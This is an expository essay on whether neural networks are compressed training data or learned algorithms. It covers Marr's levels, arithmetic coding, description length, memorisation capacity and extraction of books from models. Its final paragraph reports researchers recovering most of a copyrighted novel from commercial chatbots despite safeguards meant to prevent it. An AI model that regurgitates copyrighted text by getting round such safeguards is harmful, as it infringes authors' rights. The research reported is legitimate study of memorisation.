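# Whether trained neural networks are compressed data or algorithms

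## The dispute and the ideas behind it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training automatically adjusts these weights until the function gives useful outputs. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks with billions or even trillions of weights. Some researchers describe a trained network as a compressed store of its training data. Others describe it as a set of algorithms (step-by-step procedures for getting from an input to an output) that training found and no person wrote.

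The two descriptions came into conflict in 2026, in an argument over whether experts understand neural networks at all. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argued that experts do understand them, and that the unknown part is the data inside. Alon Zakai, who publishes as kripken and lists his fields as neuroscience and computer science, replied the next month that the algorithms are unknown too. Readers need some idea of how training works, and of what it could mean to understand a machine at one level but not another, to follow the argument.

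### What training does

A language model takes in text as strings of numbers and runs them through a long chain of simple operations, mostly multiplications by tables of weights. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). These probabilities are useless at first because the weights start out random. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that researchers begin with random weights because they have no idea how to choose good ones in advance.

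The training program then feeds in text from the training data and checks what probability the network gave to the token that really came next. From this it computes the loss, a single number that is low when the right token got a high probability and high when it got a low one. Calculus does the rest. For every weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and it moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For one weight *w*, with *L* for the loss and η for the size of the step, the update is

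*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Training then repeats the update with the next batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent. When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the weights. After that, using the network means running the chain of operations forward.

All of this fits into *microgpt*, a single file of 200 lines of Python with which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) trains and runs a small language model. "Everything else is just efficiency," he wrote. According to MarketNews, a site that reposted his guide, the model has 4,192 weights and trains in about a minute on a laptop. Its loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37, and it then produces plausible new names. If the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct character, as is usual, 3.3 is equivalent to guessing at random among 27 symbols and 2.37 to guessing among about 11.

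The dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing the code from the weights. The code is short, and a reader who knows some calculus can work through it. The weights are 4,192 decimal numbers set by training rather than written by a person, and no line of the code specifies which letters tend to follow which in a name. When Karpathy says that his file holds the full algorithmic content, he means the algorithm that trains and runs the network. Reading the file won't reveal whatever separate procedure the finished weights carry out to make up a name.

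Gyges makes the same distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, describing gradient descent as a search. The people who start the search know what the problem is, and they know afterwards that they have some solution, but they mostly do not know what the solution is. The companies that build the largest models also talk this way. Arbesman, in *‘Naches’ for our Machines*, quotes OpenAI's remark that AI is "grown more than designed" and a passage in which Anthropic compares training to evolution, a simple process with intricate products. Guest and her colleagues object to companies profiting from an air of mystery, and these companies may well do so. But the difference between code and weights is just as real in Karpathy's toy, which nobody is using to raise money.

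### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level describes the system's task, meaning what it is for and what output it should give for each input. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and how the system represents what it works on. The implementation level describes the physical machinery. The University of Edinburgh course note *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives his example of a cash register. Its task is addition, with its rules about zero, order and grouping. One possible algorithm adds the least significant digits first and carries whenever a sum exceeds nine. The implementation is wires and transistors.

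In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr described four levels and called them "nearly independent". The task and the hardware both limit which algorithms are possible, but they usually leave many open, so a person can know both thoroughly and still have to find out which algorithm is used.

Zakai's example is a traditional chess engine, whose code was written by programmers. Its task is to pick the move most likely to win. Its implementation is a program in a language such as C++, running on a processor. Between the task and the implementation, there are many possibilities. The engine may store a list of positions with their outcomes and choose the move that leads to the best outcome. Or it may calculate by trying promising moves and the replies to them, scoring the resulting boards by some rule (three points for a knight, five for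 a rook), and choosing the best. Real engines can use both stored positions and calculation.

The two kinds of engine have different weaknesses. An opponent can prepare a four-move threat against an engine that calculates only three moves deep. If the engine only has memorised positions, a few odd moves are enough to reach one it hasn't memorised, because there are far too many chess positions to memorise, and the engine will then blunder. Anyone betting on the game would want to know which kind of engine is playing, and they couldn't work that out from the rules of chess or the make of the processor.

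Memorising counts as an algorithm here, because Marr's middle level includes any way of processing information. Saying that a network runs algorithms therefore doesn't imply that it does anything sophisticated, and its algorithm could be mostly a list of memorised items.

For a network trained on chess games, the developers supply examples of what they want at the top level and the arithmetic at the bottom. Nobody specifies whether the network should memorise or calculate, or how many moves ahead it should look. Language models raise the same question in a less tidy form. Zakai gave one a scene from an invented fantasy novel with a character named Crevyzik, a name that surely appears nowhere in its training text, and the model summarised the scene correctly. The model may sort words into parts of speech and treat a name as a variable, so that any name will work. Zakai thinks something like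 this is likely but concedes that others dispute it. He adds that even if it is right, there are many ways to parse a sentence, and no one knows which the model uses.

### The positions

The dispute over whether anyone understands AI models began before the 2026 exchange. In January 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote in Communications of the ACM that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", and the magazine also published a reply that disputed his claim.

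Guest and her co-authors, who work at Radboud University in the Netherlands, published their preprint on 7 May 2026. Guest is a cognitive scientist who has long been suspicious of how people talk about AI. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025), she treats AI as a relationship in which artifacts appear to do human cognitive labour, and groups it with the abacus and the alarm clock. The preprint's target is mysterianism, the doctrine that human beings cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues call applying this doctrine to machines that engineers designed "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that engineers know a network's structure because they built it, and also know what it is for and which mapping from inputs to outputs they wanted it to approximate. Nobody can predict everything a network will do, but they point out that the same is true of pendulums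 and databases, which experts understand well enough. They add that "understanding" is not a technical term in these debates, and that people use it to sell AI by making the technology mysterious.

Zakai quotes them as saying that what remains unknown is "the data compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model". In other passages he quotes, they compare networks to databases and call them "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. They also ask why experts who understand one artificial neuron should stop understanding when there are thousands.

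Zakai published his answer on 20 June 2026. He fully accepts the top level and the bottom level, and he agrees that a network can be viewed as compressed data. But he denies that this leaves only the data to be curious about, because compressing takes a procedure and nobody has told the network which one to use. He therefore considers the two descriptions equivalent, although he admits that the data view is so far from his own that he struggles to follow it. To the question about thousands of neurons, he replies that physicists who understood a single billiard ball still learned something new from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large collections of particles behave.

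The billiard-ball reply seems right but incomplete. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly observes that a single neuron does nothing surprising, yet it is practically impossible to predict from small models which abilities will appear as networks grow. Guest and her colleagues can answer this, since they think one can understand a system without being able to predict it. Statistical mechanics is harder for them to dismiss, because there physicists had lacked a description of the whole system, which is a different problem from being unable to predict a particular particle.

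Some of the disagreement is about the word "mechanism". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, follows the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. When Guest and her co-authors say that the mechanism is known, they mean the units and connections that engineers laid down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, are looking for the organisation that training produced among those units. Zakai notes in passing that the two camps use the word differently. *The New Associationism* (2026), a work of philosophy, is closer to his view on the substance, remarking that units, activations and weighted connections reveal relatively little about what such systems do functionally.

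Apart from the choice of words, the dispute involves a factual claim that once the design and the task are known, only the data remain to be understood. For large networks, the middle level is not common knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the interpretation of networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem. Later, on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that networks are much easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told his readers that this was "not a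 significant update to the big picture". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports this judgement along with his complaint that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

Even if Cammarata's figure holds up, it concerns only labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns of the gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation. In the chess engine, for example, a person might find where the king-safety score is stored in memory and still not know how it affects the choice of move.

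### The blurry JPEG

The best-known statement of the data view is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). Chiang asked readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet and have a server with room for one per cent of its text. They would have to use lossy compression, which permanently discards some information, as the JPEG format does with photographs. They would lose exact quotations but keep the gist. He thought ChatGPT was much like this, and that its fabrications were compression artefacts. He compared them to an error by a Xerox photocopier, which printed 14.13 square metres on all three rooms of a floor plan. The original labels were 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42, but the copier's compression software had classed them as similar enough to store only one.

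In the same essay, Chiang says that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. So he did not think that being a compression rules out being an algorithm. He thought that GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had not worked out those principles, because it was nearly always right on two-digit sums but only ten per cent of the time on five-digit ones, and seemed not to carry the one. GPT-3 is now an old model. Gyges describes later studies of the inner workings of language models, which found that they appear to turn numbers into positions on a circle or a helix and add by rotation, which is neither a list of sums nor the method taught in school.

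None of this decides whether networks are intelligent or conscious. A pocket calculator runs a general algorithm, and hardly anyone asks whether it is conscious. Zakai thinks it unsound to conclude that networks might be conscious because we don't know how they work. Guest's group seems to agree, though Zakai accepts the premise and rejects only the inference. He allows that the identity of the algorithm would matter if consciousness depends on how a system processes information, which is how he reads the philosopher Daniel Dennett. That question belongs to the philosophy of mind and can wait until someone knows what the algorithms are.

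Three questions about these descriptions can be tested on actual networks. The first is whether each description is true, meaning that the weights contain a measurable amount of the training data and also carry out procedures that an experimenter can identify. The second is whether the two descriptions are equivalent, as Zakai believes. The third is whether they explain the same things. If they do, a person who knew only the data and a person who knew only the algorithm would expect the same behaviour from a network, even after someone altered its training data or its internal parts.

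## What it means to compress data

To compress data is to write it in fewer bits, and how far anyone can do that depends on how well they can predict it. If a receiver could already guess most of a text, the sender would only have to supply the surprises. In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out the exact price of a surprise. A symbol to which a model gives probability *p* costs

−log₂ *p* bits

so a symbol with probability 1/2 costs one bit, one with probability 1/8 costs three, and one with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. A symbol that the model was nearly certain of costs almost nothing. Adding up the costs of all the symbols gives the code length of the data under that model.

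The training loss is the same quantity in different units, because it uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2. The loss of Karpathy's small model fell from 3.3 to 2.37, or from about 4.8 bits per character to about 3.4. Every training step that lowers the loss therefore shortens the code for the training data, even if nobody intends to compress anything. However, if the data come from a source with fixed probabilities, no code can use fewer bits on average than the source's entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the true probabilities. A model with the wrong probabilities needs more bits than that on average.

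### From a predictor to a compressor

A letter with probability 0.45 should take 1.15 bits to encode, but we can only send whole bits. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, solves this by turning the whole message into one number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the message AIXI, in an alphabet of only A, I and X.

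The sender and receiver have the same model. Before the first letter, the model gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 in these proportions and keeps A's share, from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives the next letter a probability of 0.2 for A, 0.6 for I and 0.2 for X, so the sender divides the remaining stretch in those proportions and keeps I's share, from 0.09 to 0.36. Two more letters narrow it to the stretch from 0.322 to 0.341. The sender then repeatedly halves the line from 0 to 1, writing 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper, until the remaining piece fits inside that stretch. This takes seven halvings and gives the 7-bit code 0101010, while ordinary text storage would use 32 bits for the four letters.

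The receiver runs the procedure backwards. The number lies in A's share of the line, so the first letter is A. The receiver then uses the model to predict what follows an A, divides the line in the same way, finds the number in I's share, and repeats these steps for the remaining letters.

The width of the last stretch is the product of the four probabilities, about 0.019, and −log₂ of that is 5.7 bits. The actual code was slightly longer, at seven bits. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, note that the excess is always below two bits for the whole message, so it is negligible for a book. Researchers therefore usually report the −log₂ value as the code length without producing the code.

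Any predictor can be used to compress data, though a bad one produces a longer code. A compressor can also be used to predict, by treating continuations that add little to the length of the compressed file as likely. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a standard compression program, to continue a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords in this way, and got gibberish. The language model Chinchilla continued the same passage with grammatical sentences about peerages.

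### Exact copies, approximate copies and the shortest program

Arithmetic coding is lossless, meaning the receiver recovers every bit of the original. In lossy compression, the number of bits needed depends on how much error is acceptable. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives the standard definition of this number, Shannon's rate-distortion function *R*(*D*), which is the lowest number of bits per symbol that keeps the expected error within *D*.

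Judging a compressed copy requires choosing what counts as an error. MP3 files leave out frequencies that people mostly can't hear, but an animal that hears those frequencies would notice the loss. Qin and Zhang make the choice explicit by listing a set of observations and accepting any copy that gives the same results as the original on all of them. If any two different files would give different results on at least one observation, only an exact copy will do. Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG therefore can't be tested without a measure of blur, and his remark about keeping the gist suggests one only informally.

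The absolute limit on lossless compression of a single string is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string in some fixed programming language. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) includes a version of this counting argument. By its formula, the chance that any given method saves more than 11 bits on random data is less than one in a thousand.

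No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, but every working compressor gives an upper limit on it, and language models compress text well. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate it from the code length under a model.

### Who pays for the model?

In the AIXI example, the sender and receiver both already had the model. If the receiver doesn't have it, the sender must transmit the model too, which can change the result completely. Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech, using both ordinary compression programs and language models. The largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

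| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Images, with the model counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 70.7 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 61.9 |
| Small network with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

The paper's abstract gives even better results for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. A model of text compressed both images and sound better than the specialised formats did. The researchers attribute this to in-context learning, a large model's ability to pick up patterns from its input, here chunks of 2,048 bytes. The small network lacked this ability and more than doubled the size of the images.

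But at two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it to save half a gigabyte makes no sense, as the last column shows. Since then, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, have found a size at which the savings exceed the size of the weights. They trained networks of up to about 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of data and tested them on a gigabyte from other sources. With the weights counted, their best result on audio was 49% of the original size, against 54% for FLAC. Unlike Chinchilla, these small networks did badly on kinds of data they had not trained on.

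Counting the model in this way is known as a two-part code. The sender first transmits a model and then whatever the model leaves unpredicted, so the total is

*L*(model) + *L*(data given model)

The second term is the code length described earlier. According to the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that makes this total smallest. A more complicated model is worth having only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model's description. Qin and Zhang describe an ideal division in which the model holds reusable regularities and the remainder holds the details of particular examples. The formula doesn't enforce that division. A network can also store particular examples in its weights, which shrinks the remainder but makes the model term larger.

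Large networks appear to compress data very poorly when measured with two-part codes. Blier and Ollivier imagine that Alice and Bob both have the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard training set with ten classes of object, but only Alice has the labels. Without any learning, she can send each label in log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for a total of 166,000 bits. If she first sends a network with a million weights at 32 bits each, the weights alone take 32 million bits. The accurate network in their comparison needed more than 428 million bits, and still needed more than 14 million with methods used to shrink networks for mobile phones.

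### Sending the training instead of the weights

Alice can send less data if Bob uses his own computer to train the network too. They first agree on the network's design, its starting weights, the training procedure and the seed for any random numbers. She sends the first few labels without using a model. Both of them then train the network on those labels, and because they follow the same steps, they get exactly the same weights. Alice uses this barely trained network to encode the next batch of labels, and Bob uses his copy to decode them. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with each new batch until Bob has all the labels.

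This is the prequential code. If *p*ᵢ is the network after training on the first *i* − 1 examples, and *y*ᵢ is the next label, the total is

*L*(prequential) = −log₂ *p*₁(*y*₁) − log₂ *p*₂(*y*₂) − … − log₂ *p*ₙ(*y*ₙ)

Alice never sends any weights, but Bob can train the final network himself once he has the last label. The only fixed part of the message is the training program, which for Karpathy's model would be a 200-line file. The disadvantage is computing time, since Alice and Bob must each do all of the training.

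Blier and Ollivier used this method to compress the CIFAR-10 labels to 45,300 bits, 27% of their length without learning, with a network that classified 93% of new images correctly. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the labels shrank from 199,000 bits to 4,100. So a network with millions of weights can compress its training labels, even when the total accounts for the model. However, a large network trained on a handful of examples can assign high probability to wrong labels, so the first batches may take more bits than they would without a model. On CIFAR-10, the best network beat plain guessing after about 1,000 images but needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used early on. Blier and Ollivier reduced this problem by switching between versions of the model during encoding.

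### Regret

Once training is over, Alice and Bob can look back and ask what the same labels would have cost if Bob had owned the final network from the start. The prequential cost minus this cost in hindsight is the regret:

*R* = *L*(prequential) − *L*(data given final network)

Suppose Alice sends 4,000 labels in four equal batches, using 3.32, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8 bits per label as the network improves. The total is 7,320 bits. If the final network can encode all 4,000 labels at 0.5 bits each, it would need only 2,000 bits, so the regret is 5,320 bits. Alice could have saved that many bits if Bob had had the trained weights in advance. The data and the network design are the same in both cases, so the saving must come from information about the data that the weights now hold, which is how Blier and Ollivier interpret it. On a graph of bits per example during training, the regret is roughly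 the area between the falling curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) pictures the description length of the final model as this area.

Regret counts memorised labels as well as learned rules. Networks can memorise random labels, and a network that has done so can encode them in almost no bits. But no code can compress random labels, so the prequential code must be at least as long as the uncompressed labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the regret would therefore be at least about 166,000 bits, all of it from memorised noise. A related measure, excess description length, subtracts the final network's code length on new test data instead of on the training data. For random labels it would be near zero as long as the network doesn't become overconfident, because training doesn't help it predict new random labels. The choice between the two measures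 depends on whether memorised details should count as something learned.

Strictly speaking, a prequential code encodes only the labels, not the weights, so Blier and Ollivier's reading was a good intuition without a proof. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) now offer one, a theorem that the regret is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights.

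The description length of a network's weights here is −log₂ of the probability that training produces them, not the size of the file. The probability is taken over repeated training runs in which the images stay fixed and the labels are drawn again from their true source. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to the settings of the weights that come up more often. If training also involves chance, such as a random order of examples, the theorem covers only the information that the weights carry about the labels. Apart from that chance, the images, the labels and the training procedure determine the weights, so the average description length can't exceed the information in the labels. For CIFAR-10, the average is at most 166,000 bits for a network that takes up 428 million bits on disk.

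The theorem requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an ideal observer would, if that observer inferred the labels from the images, the final weights and knowledge of the training procedure. This condition fails if the network has underfitted, meaning that it has not learned its training data well. It also fails under strong memorisation, when the weights nearly reveal the labels, which limits the theorem's use for measuring how much a network has memorised.

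Yang and colleagues think that the condition is typically met because many sets of labels lead to the same weights, but they can't check this directly. It seems doubtful for training with a fixed seed, where changing one label would normally change at least some of the weights slightly. Even without the condition, though, the regret can fall short of the description length by no more than the number of bits the final network still needs to encode the training labels, which is small when the network fits them well. This limit holds because the prequential code is, on average, at least as long as the information in the labels, and the weights can't hold more information than the labels do.

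Their experiments instead test whether networks with higher regret generalise worse. They trained 540 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying the depth, the batch size and a penalty on large weights. For each network they compared the regret with the gap between its performance on training images and on new ones. The correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. For the best rival measure, which also uses the network's internal activity, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.72. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation between regret and the gap was again above 0.9 across 99 networks. Three of those networks had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. All three had underfitted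 badly, with less than 25% accuracy on their training data.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. Regret is the prequential cost, which comes from testing partly trained networks on examples they have not yet seen, minus the loss on the training data. The generalisation gap is also a loss on unseen examples minus a loss on training examples, so the two would probably correlate regardless of any theory about description lengths. Regret is still useful because it needs no separate test set and no estimate of probabilities over millions of weights. But the evidence so far comes from one family of image classifiers, and the same figures may not hold for language models.

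### Three claims about compressed data

People who connect neural networks with compression may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the network can be used to compress data. To test this, one measures the code length of some data under the network and adds the size of the network if the receiver lacks it. Chinchilla passes if the receiver already has a copy, and the small networks of Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues pass even if the receiver doesn't. Passing shows that the network predicts the data well, but not that it contains them. Chinchilla had almost certainly never trained on the speech recordings that it compressed so well.

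Another claim is that the weights, together with a remainder, encode the training set. This is true of practically any network, even one with random weights. As long as the network never gives the correct symbol a probability of zero, arithmetic coding can produce a remainder that the receiver can use with the network to restore the training set exactly. The claim becomes interesting only if the weights and the remainder together are smaller than the original data. For the labels of CIFAR-10, they are not smaller if Alice sends all the weights of an accurate network directly, but they are with cleverer methods such as the prequential code. For large language models, they very probably are smaller. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes, that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at one byte per token, the text would be more than 450 times the size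 of the weights, so almost any percentage saving on the text would be larger than the weights.

However, a company that trains a language model stores and distributes only the weights, not the remainder. So when Guest and her colleagues describe data as compressed or stored inside the model, or Chiang describes a blurry JPEG, their descriptions depend on the strongest claim, that the weights alone are a lossy remnant of the training data. One way to show this is to recover training texts from the weights and measure how far they differ from the originals. Getting the model to output a text is not quite enough to show that the weights contain it, because the right prompt can make a model produce almost any string. The model may also have worked out the answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly states 2¹⁰⁰, which it may have either memorized or calculated.

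In "How much do language models memorize?", Morris et al. (2025) compare code lengths. If a training text takes fewer bits to encode when the trained model is available than with only a good general model of such text, the difference is information about that text in the weights. They call this unintended memorisation, and they estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of it per weight.

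*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) also describes the training of language models as lossy compression, but it measures compression in a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. It estimates how much information these carry about the input and how much about what comes next. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the information about what comes next rose early in training. The network then slowly discarded information about the input that didn't help with prediction, which smaller models struggled to do. Across several families of models, those closer to the theoretical optimum for compression also did better on standard tests. These measurements describe how the network compresses the text that passes through it, and they don't show how much of the training set someone could recover from the weights. A network could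 discard most of the detail in every sentence it processes and still have whole pages of its training text stored in its weights.

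## How much of the training data is in the weights

The estimate of 3.6 bits per weight depends on how Morris and colleagues measure unintended memorisation. From the code length of a training text *x* under a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of such texts, they subtract its code length under the trained network:

memorisation of *x* = log₂ *p*(*x* under the trained network) − log₂ *p*(*x* under the reference model)

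Suppose a sentence takes 120 bits to encode with the reference model and 90 with the trained network. The weights then hold 30 bits about that sentence in particular. If the difference is negative, the memorisation is zero. Whatever else helps the network predict the sentence counts as generalisation, so the value of 2¹⁰⁰ hardly counts as memorised if the reference model can do arithmetic.

The result depends on which reference model is used. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model of the same family, trained on much more text, including the network's own training texts. That model has probably memorised some of those texts too, which makes the network's memorisation look smaller than it is. A weak reference model makes it look larger, because the subtraction then counts some general knowledge of English as memorisation.

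### Random strings

Random strings avoid this problem because there is nothing general to learn from them. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a whole string takes 704 bits, and learning from other strings cannot reduce that. If a trained network encodes a string in fewer bits, it must have memorized information about that string.

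Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-type networks, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of these strings. The networks memorised small sets completely. Beyond a certain set size, the total number of bits memorised stopped increasing, and the researchers took this maximum as the network's capacity. One network with 6.86 million weights had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 complete strings.

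Networks that used 16 bits for each weight had an average capacity of 3.51 bits per weight, with individual designs ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average by only about 9%, to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by other researchers of about 2 bits per weight.

These figures are lower limits on what the weights could hold, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. They also come from networks hundreds of times smaller than an ordinary language model. The relationship between size and capacity was smooth over the range Morris and colleagues tested, but applying it to billions of weights is an extrapolation.

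### The average for a large model

At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights that Morris and colleagues mention could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is at most 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, or one bit for every 520 tokens, if the storage is spread evenly. Even if every weight could store a full 32 bits, the limit would be 0.017 bits per token.

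Morris and colleagues put the size of the training text at around 7 terabytes, about 2,000 times the 3.6 gigabytes. The text was probably several times larger, because 7 terabytes is less than half a byte per token and an English token usually has several characters. The share of the text that could fit in the weights would then be even smaller.

One way to guess whether a text was in the training data is to say yes whenever the network's loss on the text falls below some cutoff. Morris and colleagues found that this test works very well when the training set is small relative to the network, but worse as the training set grows. They fitted a formula to the results and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The formula predicts that for a typical text and a model trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, as large models now are, the test does no better than chance.

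Networks memorise some texts more than others. In a network that Morris and colleagues trained on mostly English web text, the texts with the rarest words were usually the most memorised. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised texts contained other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Given a single token, the network could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence. The researchers had removed duplicates, so repetition can't explain this. A more likely reason is that the English texts helped the network predict other English texts but gave it almost no help with Japanese.

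### Memory in an invented language

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so any reference model for English can only approximate them. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing a language whose probabilities they knew exactly. It has 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at either the beginning or the end.

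A network that knows nothing about the grammar has to guess among 60 words in each of the six positions, which takes

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

A network that knows the grammar perfectly needs one bit to say where the U word goes, and then log₂ 10 bits to choose each word from its category:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

Knowing the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits per sentence. No other knowledge of the language can save more on average, so if sentences from the training data take fewer than 20.93 bits, the extra saving comes from memorizing those sentences.

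Wang and colleagues trained their networks on one million of the two million possible sentences. A network that remembered which million it had trained on could therefore save, on average, only one more bit per sentence than a network that knew only the grammar. Memorizing the training set perfectly saves far fewer bits here than learning the grammar, which also works on new sentences.

They compared networks of three sizes. In all three, the code lengths of training sentences and new sentences at first fell together towards 20.93 bits, which contradicts the view of Morris and colleagues that networks start to generalise only once their capacity is full. The smallest network's code lengths stayed near that level. The largest network went on to memorise training sentences and encode them in fewer bits, but it needed more and more bits for new ones, so it became worse at the language as a whole.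 Late in training, it gave nearly every training sentence a shorter code than the new sentences in the comparison.

### Whole books

The most direct evidence of memory in commercial language models is training text that someone extracts from them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies are known to have used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this about every ten characters throughout each book and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

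A probability of 0.1% is a stricter threshold than it sounds, because it is equivalent to a code length of 10 bits, or 0.2 bits per token. Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on novels published after the models were trained. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, so each would take about 50 bits or more to encode. The gap between 10 bits and 50 makes it very unlikely that a model could pass the test by good guessing rather than memory.

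The highest rates came from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta trained on Books3, and its close predecessor. With the standard test, the share of each book's text that fell within memorised passages in Llama 3.1 70B was:

| Book | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| *1984* | effectively all |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
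| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |

For most of the 200 books, the share was below 2%. When Cooper and colleagues drew passages at random from all of Books3, the model had memorised only about 0.6% of them. They had chosen half of the 200 books deliberately, including many popular ones, so the list gives a good idea of the range but overstates how much of a typical book is in the weights.

Each test on a separate passage starts with 50 correct tokens, so a model that can continue many passages may still be unable to recite a whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output, with no further text except some help with chapter headings. It produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

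This is compatible with an average of 0.002 bits per token, because a book takes up very little space. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters. If the model with 8 billion weights divided its capacity evenly among its training tokens, the novel's share would be about 130 bits, enough for 16 uncompressed characters. But if a good language model can compress the novel as well as Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia, it would take up only about 22 kilobytes. About 160,000 novels of that size would fit in 3.6 gigabytes if the model stored nothing else. This figure is rough, since novels may well be harder to compress than Wikipedia. Still, a model has plenty of room to memorise some entire books while storing very little of most of its training data.

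Commercial chatbots can also reproduce books, even though their developers try to prevent it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be compared directly. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect that refusal more than how much of the book is in its weights.

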